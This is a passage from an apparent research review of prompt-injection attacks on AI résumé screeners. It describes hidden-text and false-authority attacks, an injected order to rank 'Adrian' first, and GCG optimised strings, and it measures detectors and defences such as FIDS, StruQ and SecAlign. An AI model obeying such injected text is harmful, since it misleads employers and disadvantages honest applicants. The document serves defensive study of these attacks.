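A higher verdict may be correct, since the model may have underrated the candidate at first. To find cases where an upgrade would clearly be a mistake, Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience of software and machine-learning hiring to judge 61 job-candidate pairs. All three chose "not a match" for 19 of them. Without an attack, the models gave these pairs the same verdict 94.7% of the time. Under attack, they rated 42.2% of these pairs a potential or strong match, averaged over all models, attacks and positions.

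This result is the study's closest measure of how often an unsuitable candidate passes screening, but it covers only 19 pairs from at most 15 job postings. The models already favoured 5.3% of these candidates without an attack, so hidden text accounts for about 37 percentage points of the 42.2%. The average also includes GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning. If those two were as vulnerable here as in the full sample, the other ten settings averaged about 32%.

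### How much of the success is noise?

Mu and colleagues ran the models at their default temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. The obvious check is to resubmit the unaltered profiles and count how many verdicts rise, but they report no such test. They also count only rises, so a verdict that varies randomly between two levels can increase the success rate but can't reduce it.

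The weakest attack can roughly substitute for the missing check on chance. Adding keywords raised only 6.6% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts, so chance alone probably raises not many more than 7%, unless the keywords also lowered the model's verdicts on some candidates. Chance can therefore explain very little of the 97.5% for relaxed requirements on that model, though it might explain the entire effect of keywords. For GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, no attack had a success rate low enough to give a similar limit.

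LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Cyber Security* documents a commercial test with the same gap, which the company offers through its own platform. Each case covers one job requirement, such as five years of leading a professional kitchen. The system under test judges an applicant against that requirement once with neutral documents and once with each of five altered versions. Two of these contain plain persuasion and two contain explicit instructions, placed in either the résumé or an extra document. The fifth adds rare Unicode characters meant to disrupt how the model splits text into tokens. The score is the share of attempts that fail to improve the outcome. LatticeFlow AI publishes no results there for any system, so an employer can learn from the method but can't compare products.

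The test leaves out applicants whom the system already rates a match, since their rating can't rise. But it identifies them from a single run, so some applicants who were rated lower by chance in that run will do better in the next one whatever their documents contain, and the test will count this as a successful attack. It also counts a move from "no match" to "unknown" as a success. In an illustration from LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Robustness*, a few spelling mistakes cause that move.

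Mu and colleagues calculate their attack success rate as a share of all candidates, including those who already had the top verdict, which makes lenient models look safer than they are. Qwen3 8B without reasoning rated 19% of unaltered candidates a strong match, so attacks could succeed on only about 81% of them. The false notice about requirements succeeded on 81.2%, so if the two samples are comparable, it raised practically every candidate who wasn't already rated a strong match.

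### Disagreement about the right verdict

An attack success rate is also hard to interpret when judges disagree about the correct verdict. Mu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that several judges would reach by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 8B without reasoning and the small DeepSeek model, kappa was 0.079 on 463 unaltered pairs, and all three gave the same verdict on only 20.7% of them. The human annotators' kappa was only a little higher, at 0.122 for the three verdicts and 0.167 after the researchers merged potential and strong matches.

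Much of the disagreement between models comes from differences in strictness. DeepSeek rated 80.3% of the candidates a potential or strong match and Gemini 19.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 60% of them. But their published rate of agreement implies that DeepSeek accepted about 98% of the candidates Gemini accepted, compared with 80% if the verdicts had been unrelated. An attack that raises a candidate to a potential match on Gemini may therefore only produce the verdict DeepSeek would have given the unaltered résumé. Replacing one model with the other would change more verdicts than any of the four attacks did on either model.

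Hidden text can still do harm, because it helps only the applicants who use it, whereas a strict model is strict with everyone. But an employer can't use the general success rates to work out how many unqualified people would reach an interview, because those rates measure how easily a model's verdict changes.

### False authority and lowered standards of evidence

Besides comparing the verdict formats discussed earlier, Roy and colleagues tested whether applicants and staff could change hiring decisions without permission. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The résumés were artificial, which let them control which qualifications each one contained. The system's instructions were to shortlist a candidate only if the résumé met every mandatory requirement.

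To test attacks by applicants, Roy and colleagues put three kinds of text into the résumés. An outcome override claims that a manager has already selected the candidate and tells the model to mark every requirement as met. A false claim of authority says that the organisation has approved an exception and waived the missing qualifications. The third kind, which they call evidence manipulation, says that this is only a preliminary review, so the model should accept related experience as sufficient and leave the gaps for later. It doesn't ask for a particular decision, but like the false notices in the study by Mu and colleagues, it changes the standard the model applies while leaving the candidate's history alone.

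The researchers placed the text at the top, middle or end of the résumé and presented the résumé to the model in five ways:

- as plain text with no protection
- with a warning that the résumé is untrusted data and never a source of instructions
- with the warning and explicit markers at the start and end of the résumé
- with the warning and a special character in place of every space, so that the whole résumé looks different from the instructions
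- with the warning and the résumé in Base64, an encoding that the model has to decode before reading

Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied with the hidden text. Roy and colleagues say that separating the résumé from the instructions reduces the risk from about 96% to below 6%, but these figures can't describe every model, and 96% is unlikely to be the average over all four if one complied much less often. Combining the warning with marked spaces greatly reduced compliance in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply. The warning alone stopped every observed attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Roy and colleagues report these results by model and protection, so it is unclear which of the three forms of text works best.

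Nemotron's apparent susceptibility to the attack may partly reflect a tendency to shortlist weak candidates anyway. In the researchers' separate test of pass/fail verdicts, removing three required qualifications made Nemotron shortlist less often for only two of the 14 jobs. If it shortlists most weak candidates, it might have shortlisted the same candidates without the attack. However, the attack experiment used stricter instructions, so this tendency may have been weaker there.

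Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, but an applicant who knew about a defence might word the text differently. They also didn't measure whether the defences distort how honest résumés are assessed, which is a concern because the defences that Mu and colleagues tried caused some false rejections.

The same audit used 56 résumés to test manipulation by insiders. An employee without permission asked the model to waive a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. With only the hiring rule in place, the models complied 65% of the time. Telling them that no user could change the rule cut this to 6%, as did listing the users who could make exceptions. Marking the spaces in the employee's request reduced it further, to about 1%. The application supplied the user's identity separately, so an employee couldn't gain permission by typing an administrator's name.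 With the permission list and the marking together, three of the four models still granted every request from authorized users.

Roy and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave in 2,191 comparisons where the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of those decisions (about 4%), a rate that was presumably low because many of the comparisons came from protected set-ups. In all 93, the justification also contained a new fault, such as marking a requirement as met when the résumé didn't support it. A new fault appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held.

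A recruiter who reads only the model's explanation may find apparent support for a manipulated decision. In an example from LatticeFlow AI, the system quotes the attacker's hidden sentence as evidence that the candidate is exceptionally qualified. To catch this, the recruiter would have to check whether that sentence appears on the visible page.

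## How common is hidden text in résumés, and how well can it be detected?

About one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text that seems meant to influence hiring software. This estimate comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran an automatic detector over 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. It flagged 2,030 of them.

Of the résumés, 83,277 came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants with jobs and were dated July 2024 to November 2025. The detector flagged 993 of these (1.19%). The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019. The detector flagged 1,037 (0.91%).

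### How the detectors find hidden text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and both look for text that a program can extract but a person can't see. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD), starts with four rules. It marks a piece of text as suspicious if any of these is true:

- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text is almost the same colour as the background.
- The pixels in that part of the page hardly vary in brightness.
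- Less than 1.5% of that part of the page contains anything other than background.

HCD's colour rule treats each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and flags text when the distance between its colour and the background is within a limit of 15. White text on a white page has a distance of 0. Pale grey text 8 steps darker than white on all three numbers has a distance of √(8² + 8² + 8²), or about 13.9, so the rule catches that too. The last two rules are for text that has a normal size and colour in the file but leaves no mark on the page, for instance because it is transparent.

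Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reproduces a post by Ya'el Courtney, a researcher hiring a lab technician, who found white text in a 2.25-point font in the applications she received. That text would break both of the first two rules.

About 2% of résumés break at least one rule. HCD sends only the suspicious passages from these résumés to a language model, which labels each passage as either an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident. One passage labeled as manipulation is enough to flag the résumé.

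The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA), uses a language model rather than fixed rules. It turns every page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to the model, which lists any extracted text it can't find in the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. This can catch a hiding method that no rule describes, but the model has to read the whole document.

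VDA is therefore much slower and more expensive. When both detectors used GPT-5, HCD took an average of 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé, while VDA took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. For 200,000 résumés, that comes to about $20 for HCD and $2,680 for VDA. VDA also timed out on many documents, especially very long ones. This was the main reason only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the matching sample got a valid result from both detectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time instead. An employer using VDA would need a policy for résumés it can't finish checking, because if they were passed unchecked, applicants could avoid detection by submitting a very long file.

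### How often a flag is right

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two detectors' results on those 62,029 résumés and checked some résumés from each group by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was actually in the file, it was invisible or hard for a reader to see, and its content looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening software.

| Verdict | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
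|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only HCD flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only VDA flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use these figures to estimate each detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. HCD flagged 793 résumés, 517 in the first row and 276 in the second. If all of the first group and 60% of the second were real cases, about 683 flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for VDA.

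HCD's false alarms typically came from the résumé's design, such as decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by file-conversion tools, and oddly formatted headers and footers. VDA's false alarms often came from the language model, which sometimes misidentified plainly visible text as hidden, particularly in long documents.

An employer that received 10,000 résumés like these could expect HCD to flag about 110 correctly and 18 wrongly. Running VDA on just those 128 would cost less than $2. Keeping only the résumés that both detectors flag would leave about 83, probably with very few false alarms, since all 100 such résumés that the researchers checked had been flagged correctly. But the employer would miss about 33 résumés that only one detector correctly flagged.

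Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the applicant cheated. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said in Duke University's announcement that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. The reviewers had no way to know who had added the text, although they could judge its purpose.

### Could the true figure be higher or lower than 1%?

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound because HCD misses some hidden text. But the 2,030 flagged résumés also include false alarms. If 86.1% of the flags are correct, about 1,750 of those résumés contain hidden text, which lowers the estimate to 0.9%.

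Even this correction is uncertain, because the researchers checked flags by hand only in the matching sample, where HCD wrongly flagged about 0.18% of all résumés. HCD flagged a smaller share of résumés in the applicant tracking systems. If it wrongly flagged the same 0.18% there, about a fifth of its flags in those systems were wrong.

The true figure could also be higher. A hand check of 100 résumés that both detectors had passed found no hidden text, but the sample was small. If 3% of all the passed résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none about one time in twenty. 3% of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, two and a half times as many as the two detectors correctly flagged in total. The hand check alone therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 4%. To bring the possible missed rate down to 0.1%, the researchers would have to check about 3,000 passed résumés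 and find no hidden text.

The overlap between the detectors suggests that they missed far fewer than that. VDA caught 517 of HCD's roughly 683 real cases, or 76%. If VDA was equally good at catching the cases HCD missed, the 41 it found would be 76% of about 54, and only 13 would have escaped both detectors. That number is probably too low, because both detectors depend on text extraction and on GPT-5, so a trick that evades one may well evade the other. Still, the true rate is probably much closer to 1% than to 4%.

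### Why software that reads only the text fails

Most general-purpose tools for detecting prompt injection examine only the text. Zhang and colleagues tested three detection tools on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Meta's PromptGuard is a classifier trained on examples of attacks. PromptArmor uses a language model to check whether the input contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a language model trained to be sensitive to injected instructions, so that its response reveals the attack.

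The researchers published precision and recall, which is the share of the injected résumés that a tool catches. Those figures work out to the following numbers of résumés:

| Tool | Injected résumés caught, out of 100 | Other résumés flagged, out of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel caught the largest share of injected résumés, but it flagged nearly every applicant. Of the 10,000 résumés, 1% contained hidden text, and an applicant flagged by DataSentinel was no more likely to have it than one picked at random.

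Because hidden text is rare, detecting it reliably would be hard even for a much better tool. A tool that caught 90 of the 100 injected résumés and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other 9,900 would produce 198 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of all résumés contained hidden text, about five in six of the same tool's flags would be correct. An employer therefore can't judge a detector from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing how common hidden text was in the test.

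PromptArmor and PromptGuard, by contrast, raise few false alarms but miss almost everything, because they look for commands and most hidden text in résumés contains none. Once extracted, a hidden line that lists three programming tools is identical to a visible line that lists them. The font, colour and position on the page show that the line was hidden, but a tool that receives only the extracted words doesn't have that information.

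The comparison is slightly unfair to these two tools. If the 100 injected résumés had the same mix as the whole matching sample, only nine or ten contained a command, and PromptArmor's seven catches may have included most of those. The test set also can't be used to measure how much better HCD and VDA are, because the researchers picked the injected résumés only from those that both had flagged.

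Barach's ResumeShield also treats concealment as a warning sign. It looks for invisible characters, hidden page elements and words that mix alphabets, as well as command-like wording. It caught 68 of 72 artificial résumés with injected text, and all four it missed had a reworded command in plain view. Barach argues that attackers can reword a command to get past a filter, but can avoid the concealment checks only by leaving the command where a recruiter can read it.

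That argument works for commands but not for false qualifications, which look normal in visible text. ResumeShield's test is also far from real conditions. More than two-thirds of the test documents contained an attack, and ResumeShield couldn't read PDFs. It raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. At that rate, an employer with 9,900 honest applicants would wrongly flag almost 900 of them.

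### What applicants hide

Data injection, with no command to the model, appeared in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching sample and 95.7% of those in the applicant tracking systems. The hidden text was most often a list of skills. Other résumés hid descriptions of past jobs, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement.

Instruction injection was therefore rare. The percentages imply about 94 cases in the matching sample and 45 in the other, or roughly one résumé in 1,400 overall. News coverage has often failed to distinguish hidden instructions from other hidden text. Duke University's announcement says that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden "instructions", and Black Enterprise repeated the claim.

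About 60% of the résumés with commands combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then to give a favourable verdict. About 28% only asked for the job or a good rating. A few falsely stated that the applicant had already passed the screening.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer data injection because it works on more kinds of software, including parsers that drop commands. Habit may also explain the preference. Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023) describes people pasting keywords or the whole job description into a résumé in white text, a trick aimed at software that did little more than match words. Most of the hidden text in the 2019 résumés was also of this kind, and it predates the use of language models in screening.

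The researchers found no machine-optimised attacks, in which a program searches for a string of characters that pushes a particular model towards the desired answer. Applicants would find such strings difficult to produce without access to the employer's system, so it isn't surprising that they are rare. But HCD might also overlook them, since its language model has to classify hidden passages as deliberate or accidental, and these strings often look like nonsense that could easily pass for a file-conversion error.

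Hidden text appeared in most kinds of application. In the matching sample, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. Technology workers had the most cases, mainly because there were so many of them, and their rate was close to average. Some of the highest rates were in small groups such as arts and design, where a few cases can change the rate substantially. Designers may also use more decorative text, which causes false alarms. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use these group figures to screen applicants.

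### Is hidden text becoming more common?

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that hidden injections have increased noticeably over the past one to two years. Their own figures are less straightforward. In the applicant tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés changed as follows:

| Period | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 to second half of 2023 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| First and second halves of 2024 | about 1.2% |
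| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

The rate jumped in 2024 and had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2025. It also fell in the matching sample, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025. Monthly rates in that sample ranged from 0.8% to 1.6%, but much of that variation could be chance. With about 4,900 résumés a month, most months would be expected to fall between 0.9% and 1.5% even if the true rate were constant.

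The estimated number of résumés with hidden text in the matching product did keep rising, increasing sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to Duke University's announcement. Since the rate fell by a third, the product must have been handling about ten times as many résumés as before. The increase means more work for whoever has to check the flags, but it doesn't mean that applicants had become more likely to hide text. Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés* wrongly reported the same figure as a 700% increase in prevalence. A sevenfold rise is a 600% increase, and it was in the number of résumés with hidden text, not their prevalence.

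The cause of the 2024 jump in the rate is unclear. Zhang and colleagues think that applicants had heard more about prompt injection after a widely reported incident with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and warnings from security organisations. That might explain an increase in hidden commands, but most of the hidden text contained no commands. A revival of the old white-text trick fits the evidence at least as well. Fortune (2024) reported in December that job seekers were using the trick again, although a report so late in the year could be a result of the trend rather than a cause.

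The researchers suggest that the later fall happened because applicants had become afraid of getting caught. Hidden commands may have followed a different trend from hidden keywords. In The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, recruiters, companies and applicants said that hidden commands to chatbots became much more common in 2025. Commands do make up a larger share of the hidden text in the matching sample than in the older sample. But the two samples also come from different sources, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of commands by year.

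### Why employers' and vendors' counts differ

Companies that process applications have given reporters very different figures. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, told the New York Times that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI.

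Part of the gap arises because ManpowerGroup's 10% figure covers only résumés scanned by its new AI system, as Dodds (2025) reports in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* Max Leaming, the company's head of data science, put the share of all its résumés at "probably" a single-digit percentage.

The companies may also be counting different things. ManpowerGroup's figure covers all hidden text, whatever its purpose, while Zhang and colleagues counted only text that seemed intended to influence the screening. Their four rules alone flagged about 2% of résumés, and the language model then classified between a third and a half of those as accidental. A company that skipped the second step would report a rate up to about twice as high. That would still be far below 10%, so ManpowerGroup may receive an unusual mix of applications or have a detector that raises many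 false alarms. Leaming told Dodds that recruiters or services that send out résumés might be adding the text, since some of them get paid when an application succeeds. A staffing company could well see more of this than an ordinary employer.

Survey figures are much higher still. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. That is the share of people who have ever done it, whereas the company's own 1% is a share of résumés, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But if the 41% send as many applications as everyone else, a 1% rate would mean they hide text in only about one application in forty. Someone who believes the trick works would surely use it more often. More likely, some respondents were thinking of ordinary keyword tailoring.

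In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught an applicant hiding a prompt in a résumé. Hidden text could still be rare. If 1% of résumés contain it, a manager who reads 25 résumés has a 22% chance of receiving at least one that does. Most managers read far more than 25, and many probably received a résumé with hidden text without noticing.

### Does hidden text get anyone an interview?

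Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether hidden text affects hiring decisions. Their data contained no such decisions, and they chose not to test attacks on live screening systems because doing so could have harmed real applicants. Laboratory experiments show that hidden text can change a language model's assessment of a résumé, but they leave out the filters, parsers and recruiters that a real application has to get past.

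The remaining evidence is anecdotal. A recent graduate told the New York Times that she sent about 60 applications with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden praise that ChatGPT had helped her write, sent about 30 more applications, and got six interviews. If the two sets of applications were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. But she could have sent the second set for different jobs, at a better time of year, or with more practice at applying. Newspapers are also less likely to report on people who try the trick and hear nothing back.

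People who work in recruitment are mostly sceptical that hidden text works. Leaming said the odds of success were reasonable two years earlier but are now very slim, though he has an interest in saying so because his company runs one of the detectors. The recruiting consultant Mike Peditto said he couldn't think of a legitimate applicant tracking system on which it would work. ManpowerGroup has also acknowledged that some hidden commands get through and that it discovers them only later, including one to always rank someone named Adrian first. Another applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the data of a headshot photo. HCD and VDA probably wouldn't find that code, because both start from the text on the page, but it also wouldn't affect a screening system that reads only that text.

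Some recruiters reject applicants who hide text in their résumés. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden instructions, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding them. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, rejects anyone whose résumé contains hidden text and told the New York Times that she finds some almost every week.

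A policy like Park's will sometimes punish applicants for hidden text that their template or recruitment agency added. If an employer automates the policy, applicants whom the detector flags by mistake will be rejected too. Barach points out that these mistakes are unlikely to affect applicants equally, because unusual formatting depends on which tools and templates an applicant can get. He recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, along with the text that triggered the flag.

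Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a hidden command to ChatGPT at the bottom of a résumé without any special software, by changing all the text to black. He phoned the applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, who admitted that he had copied the idea from TikTok. Oliver didn't get the job. A phone call like that also gives an applicant who didn't know about the text a chance to say so.

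## Can a screening model be trained or built to resist manipulation?

Some defences make a language model much less likely to follow a command in a résumé. None can verify a plainly written qualification. In an experiment on real career histories, they also made the model reject many candidates who had hidden nothing.

### Cleaning the document

An employer can remove hidden text without evaluating its content. The software passes the model only the text visible on the displayed page, which excludes skills listed in hidden text as well as hidden commands. This is also gentler than flagging or rejecting applicants, because someone whose template contains stray white text loses only that text.

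Barach's defence, ResumeShield, cleans a résumé in three steps. It first discards anything a browser wouldn't display, then deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, and finally blanks out phrases that match a list of known commands. Barach tested different combinations of these steps on 72 attacked résumés. Blanking out phrases alone left 61.1% of the attacks working, discarding undisplayed text alone left 33.3%, and all three steps left 16.7%.

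These percentages depend heavily on the mix of tricks Barach chose for the test. The 72 résumés use nine ways of delivering a command, with eight résumés for each, and half of the commands avoid the wording on the list. Discarding text that isn't displayed should defeat six of the nine methods, which leaves 24 résumés, or 33.3%. The other steps then catch the half that use wording on the list, which leaves 12, or 16.7%.

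ResumeShield can't yet clean PDFs. Doing so requires working out what is visible on the page, and crude rules can fail. For example, a rule that deletes all white text would also delete a readable white heading on a dark sidebar.

The software could instead have the model read an image of each page, although the model might still pick up very faint text. In *Meta-SecAlign*, a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) note that vision models have traditionally been easier to manipulate than text models. They cite a recent image-based attack that worked on a model trained with their method.

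### Filtering out commands

A filter can look for the commands themselves, whether or not they are hidden. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes one developed at the job site Indeed. The researchers used a language model to expand 737 injections from real résumés and about 40 of their own into 10,000 variants, then trained a small language model on résumés containing these variants. Training raised the share of injections it caught in an artificial test set from 2% to 95%. In the full system, the small model passes suspicious résumés to a larger one for a second check. This takes about a tenth of a second per résumé on average, and fees for the larger model come to about $14 per million résumés.

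The researchers also tried the two-model system on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained an injection. It caught 165 of those and wrongly flagged three of the other 1,777. But they had found the injections with another language-model classifier, so the test leaves out any that the classifier missed.

Injections of this kind are also rare. Augey and colleagues estimate that at least about 0.01% of résumés contain them. At that rate, a million résumés would produce about 98 correct flags and 1,700 false ones. The number of false alarms could be much lower, since the estimate is based on three résumés and the honest résumés in the test may have looked unusually suspicious. Very short commands were the hardest to catch. GPT-5 mini missed a three-word request to be hired, which could just as easily have been sincere.

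### Marking where the résumé begins and ends

In its last step, ResumeShield puts the cleaned résumé between two markers and adds a warning to the employer's instructions that the text between them is untrusted. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't fake the end of the document. The markers and the warning add about 220 characters to the input.

In Barach's test, this step alone stopped every attack, but it could hardly have failed because the simulated screener never obeys a command between the markers. A real model may obey one, and Barach acknowledges that a model without special training will only partly respect the boundary. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, for example, Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying with hidden text despite a warning and marked spaces. Employers should still mark the boundary because it takes almost no effort, but they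 need to test whether their own model respects it.

### A warning and special training, tested on résumés

Mu and colleagues tested two defences against their four attacks. One is a one-sentence warning in the model's instructions, which tells it to rate anyone who tries to cheat as "not a match". The other is a training method called FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation).

The FIDS training data consists of 10,000 examples from UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot conversations. Each example has an unrelated instruction from another example inserted at a random point between two sentences, and the model is trained to identify the instruction that doesn't belong. Since these instructions are not inherently malicious, the model has to detect that they are out of place. The training data contains no résumés, so the method relies on this skill carrying over to hiring.

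The table shows how often each attack raised a candidate's verdict, averaged over four positions in the profile. The last row gives the share of profiles without an attack that the model rated a potential or strong match.

| | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented job | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
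| Relaxed requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The warning had almost no effect on attacks that used a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements, perhaps because the model treated the notice as the employer's and so did not classify it as manipulation. FIDS helped more, but over half of these attacks still succeeded. With both defences together, about two in five succeeded.

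The warning worked better on some other models. It cut the false notice's success rate from 97.5% to 44.2% on GPT-4o mini and from 50.8% to 20.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it cut the success rate of direct instructions from 82.6% to 8.4%, but that of invented jobs only from 99.6% to 85.9%. Mu and colleagues don't report how the warning affected honest candidates on these models, so some of the improvement may come from stricter verdicts on everyone.

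### What the defences cost honest candidates

With both defences, the share of honest candidates accepted fell from 46.2% to 26.8%, a drop of about two-fifths. The warning alone reduced this share by more than a quarter, probably in part because it instructs the model to reject anyone suspected of manipulation. FIDS includes no such instruction but reduced the share by nearly as much.

Some of the lost acceptances may have been correct rejections, since nobody established the right verdict for each candidate. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 19.9% of what appears to be the same set of candidates. But an employer that adds a security measure doesn't expect it to raise the hiring standard as well. A stricter model also gives fewer high verdicts to attacked résumés, so part of the fall in attack success rates may come from strictness rather than from spotting manipulation.

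The trade-off looks worse when few applicants cheat. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them hide text, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues found. If the figures in the table carried over, the two defences together would stop between 10 and 40 successful attacks, depending on the type of attack, and about 1,900 honest applicants would lose their acceptance. FIDS alone would stop at most 26 attacks, and about 1,000 honest applicants would lose their acceptance.

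Mu and colleagues recommend FIDS as the default for working systems, with acceptance thresholds adjusted to offset the false rejections. These numbers don't support using FIDS without that adjustment, and they didn't test whether the adjustment works.

### Which model was it, and could it still do the job?

Mu and colleagues don't name the model behind these results, but it is almost certainly Qwen3 8B without reasoning. That model accepted exactly 46.2% of 463 unaltered candidates elsewhere in the study, and the acceptance rate with each defence corresponds to a whole number of people out of 463. Attack success rates against it without a defence are also close to those in the table. The results therefore describe one small open model, and a larger one might reject fewer honest candidates.

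It is less clear whether the model still completes the screening task after FIDS training. Mu and colleagues write in one passage that the training responses point out the foreign instruction and then answer the original question. In another, they write that the model learns to notify the user "without completing the original task". Their published example ends by asking the user for clarification.

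If the trained model responded like that to an attacked résumé, the hiring system would receive a notice instead of a verdict. The attack would appear to have failed because it hadn't produced a higher verdict, even though the model hadn't assessed the candidate. Mu and colleagues don't say how often this happened. The model must still have given verdicts on many unaltered profiles, because it accepted more than a third of them.

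### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign are better-known training methods from general security research. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the missing boundary between instructions and data to the design of early payphones, which sent control signals over the voice channel until engineers moved those signals to a separate channel.

StruQ is meant to do the same for a language model. The application supplies its instructions and the data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved markers after removing anything in the data that could pass for one. The model is trained partly on examples with an extra instruction in the data, and learns to answer as if that instruction weren't there.

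In tests on Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. On Llama, the success rate of attacks written by another language model fell from 97% to 9%. The strongest attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. StruQ reduced GCG's success rate only from 97% to 58%.

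SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to an input containing an injected instruction, so that it favours the answer that does the original task over the one that obeys the injection. In a hiring system, the favoured answer would be the verdict that the same résumé gets without the injection. That seems a better goal than that of the warning Mu and colleagues tested, because a wrong suspicion wouldn't automatically lead to a rejection.

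Training a model to resist injections can still make it ignore legitimate instructions. When the Meta-SecAlign researchers applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, the share of software-tool tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's real request. The researchers moved about half of the injections to the beginning and used the model's own earlier answers as training material. With both changes, the largest drop on any of eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points.

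The revised training also helped the model handle text that merely looks like an instruction. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before. This could matter in hiring because résumés often describe duties as commands, such as "manage the night shift".

GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the revised model, down from 98.1%. Applicants can't normally run this attack on an employer's private model because it requires access to the model's internals. But the researchers have published their defended models, so anyone could find a working string on a copy and then send it to an employer that uses the same model. The researchers also cite newer search methods that defeat this kind of defence, and conclude that prompt injection "is not solved". The StruQ paper uses a résumé screener as an example of a system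 that needs protection, but its tests, like those for Meta-SecAlign, cover general tasks rather than hiring decisions.

### Results for larger commercial models

A 2026 revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper includes results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which now have successors. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and none came from hiring.

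| Test | Type of task | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | Llama with Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Text | 95.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| SEP | Text | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| TaskTracker | Text | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| InjecAgent | Using tools | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo | Using tools | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| WASP, attack completed | Browsing the web | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

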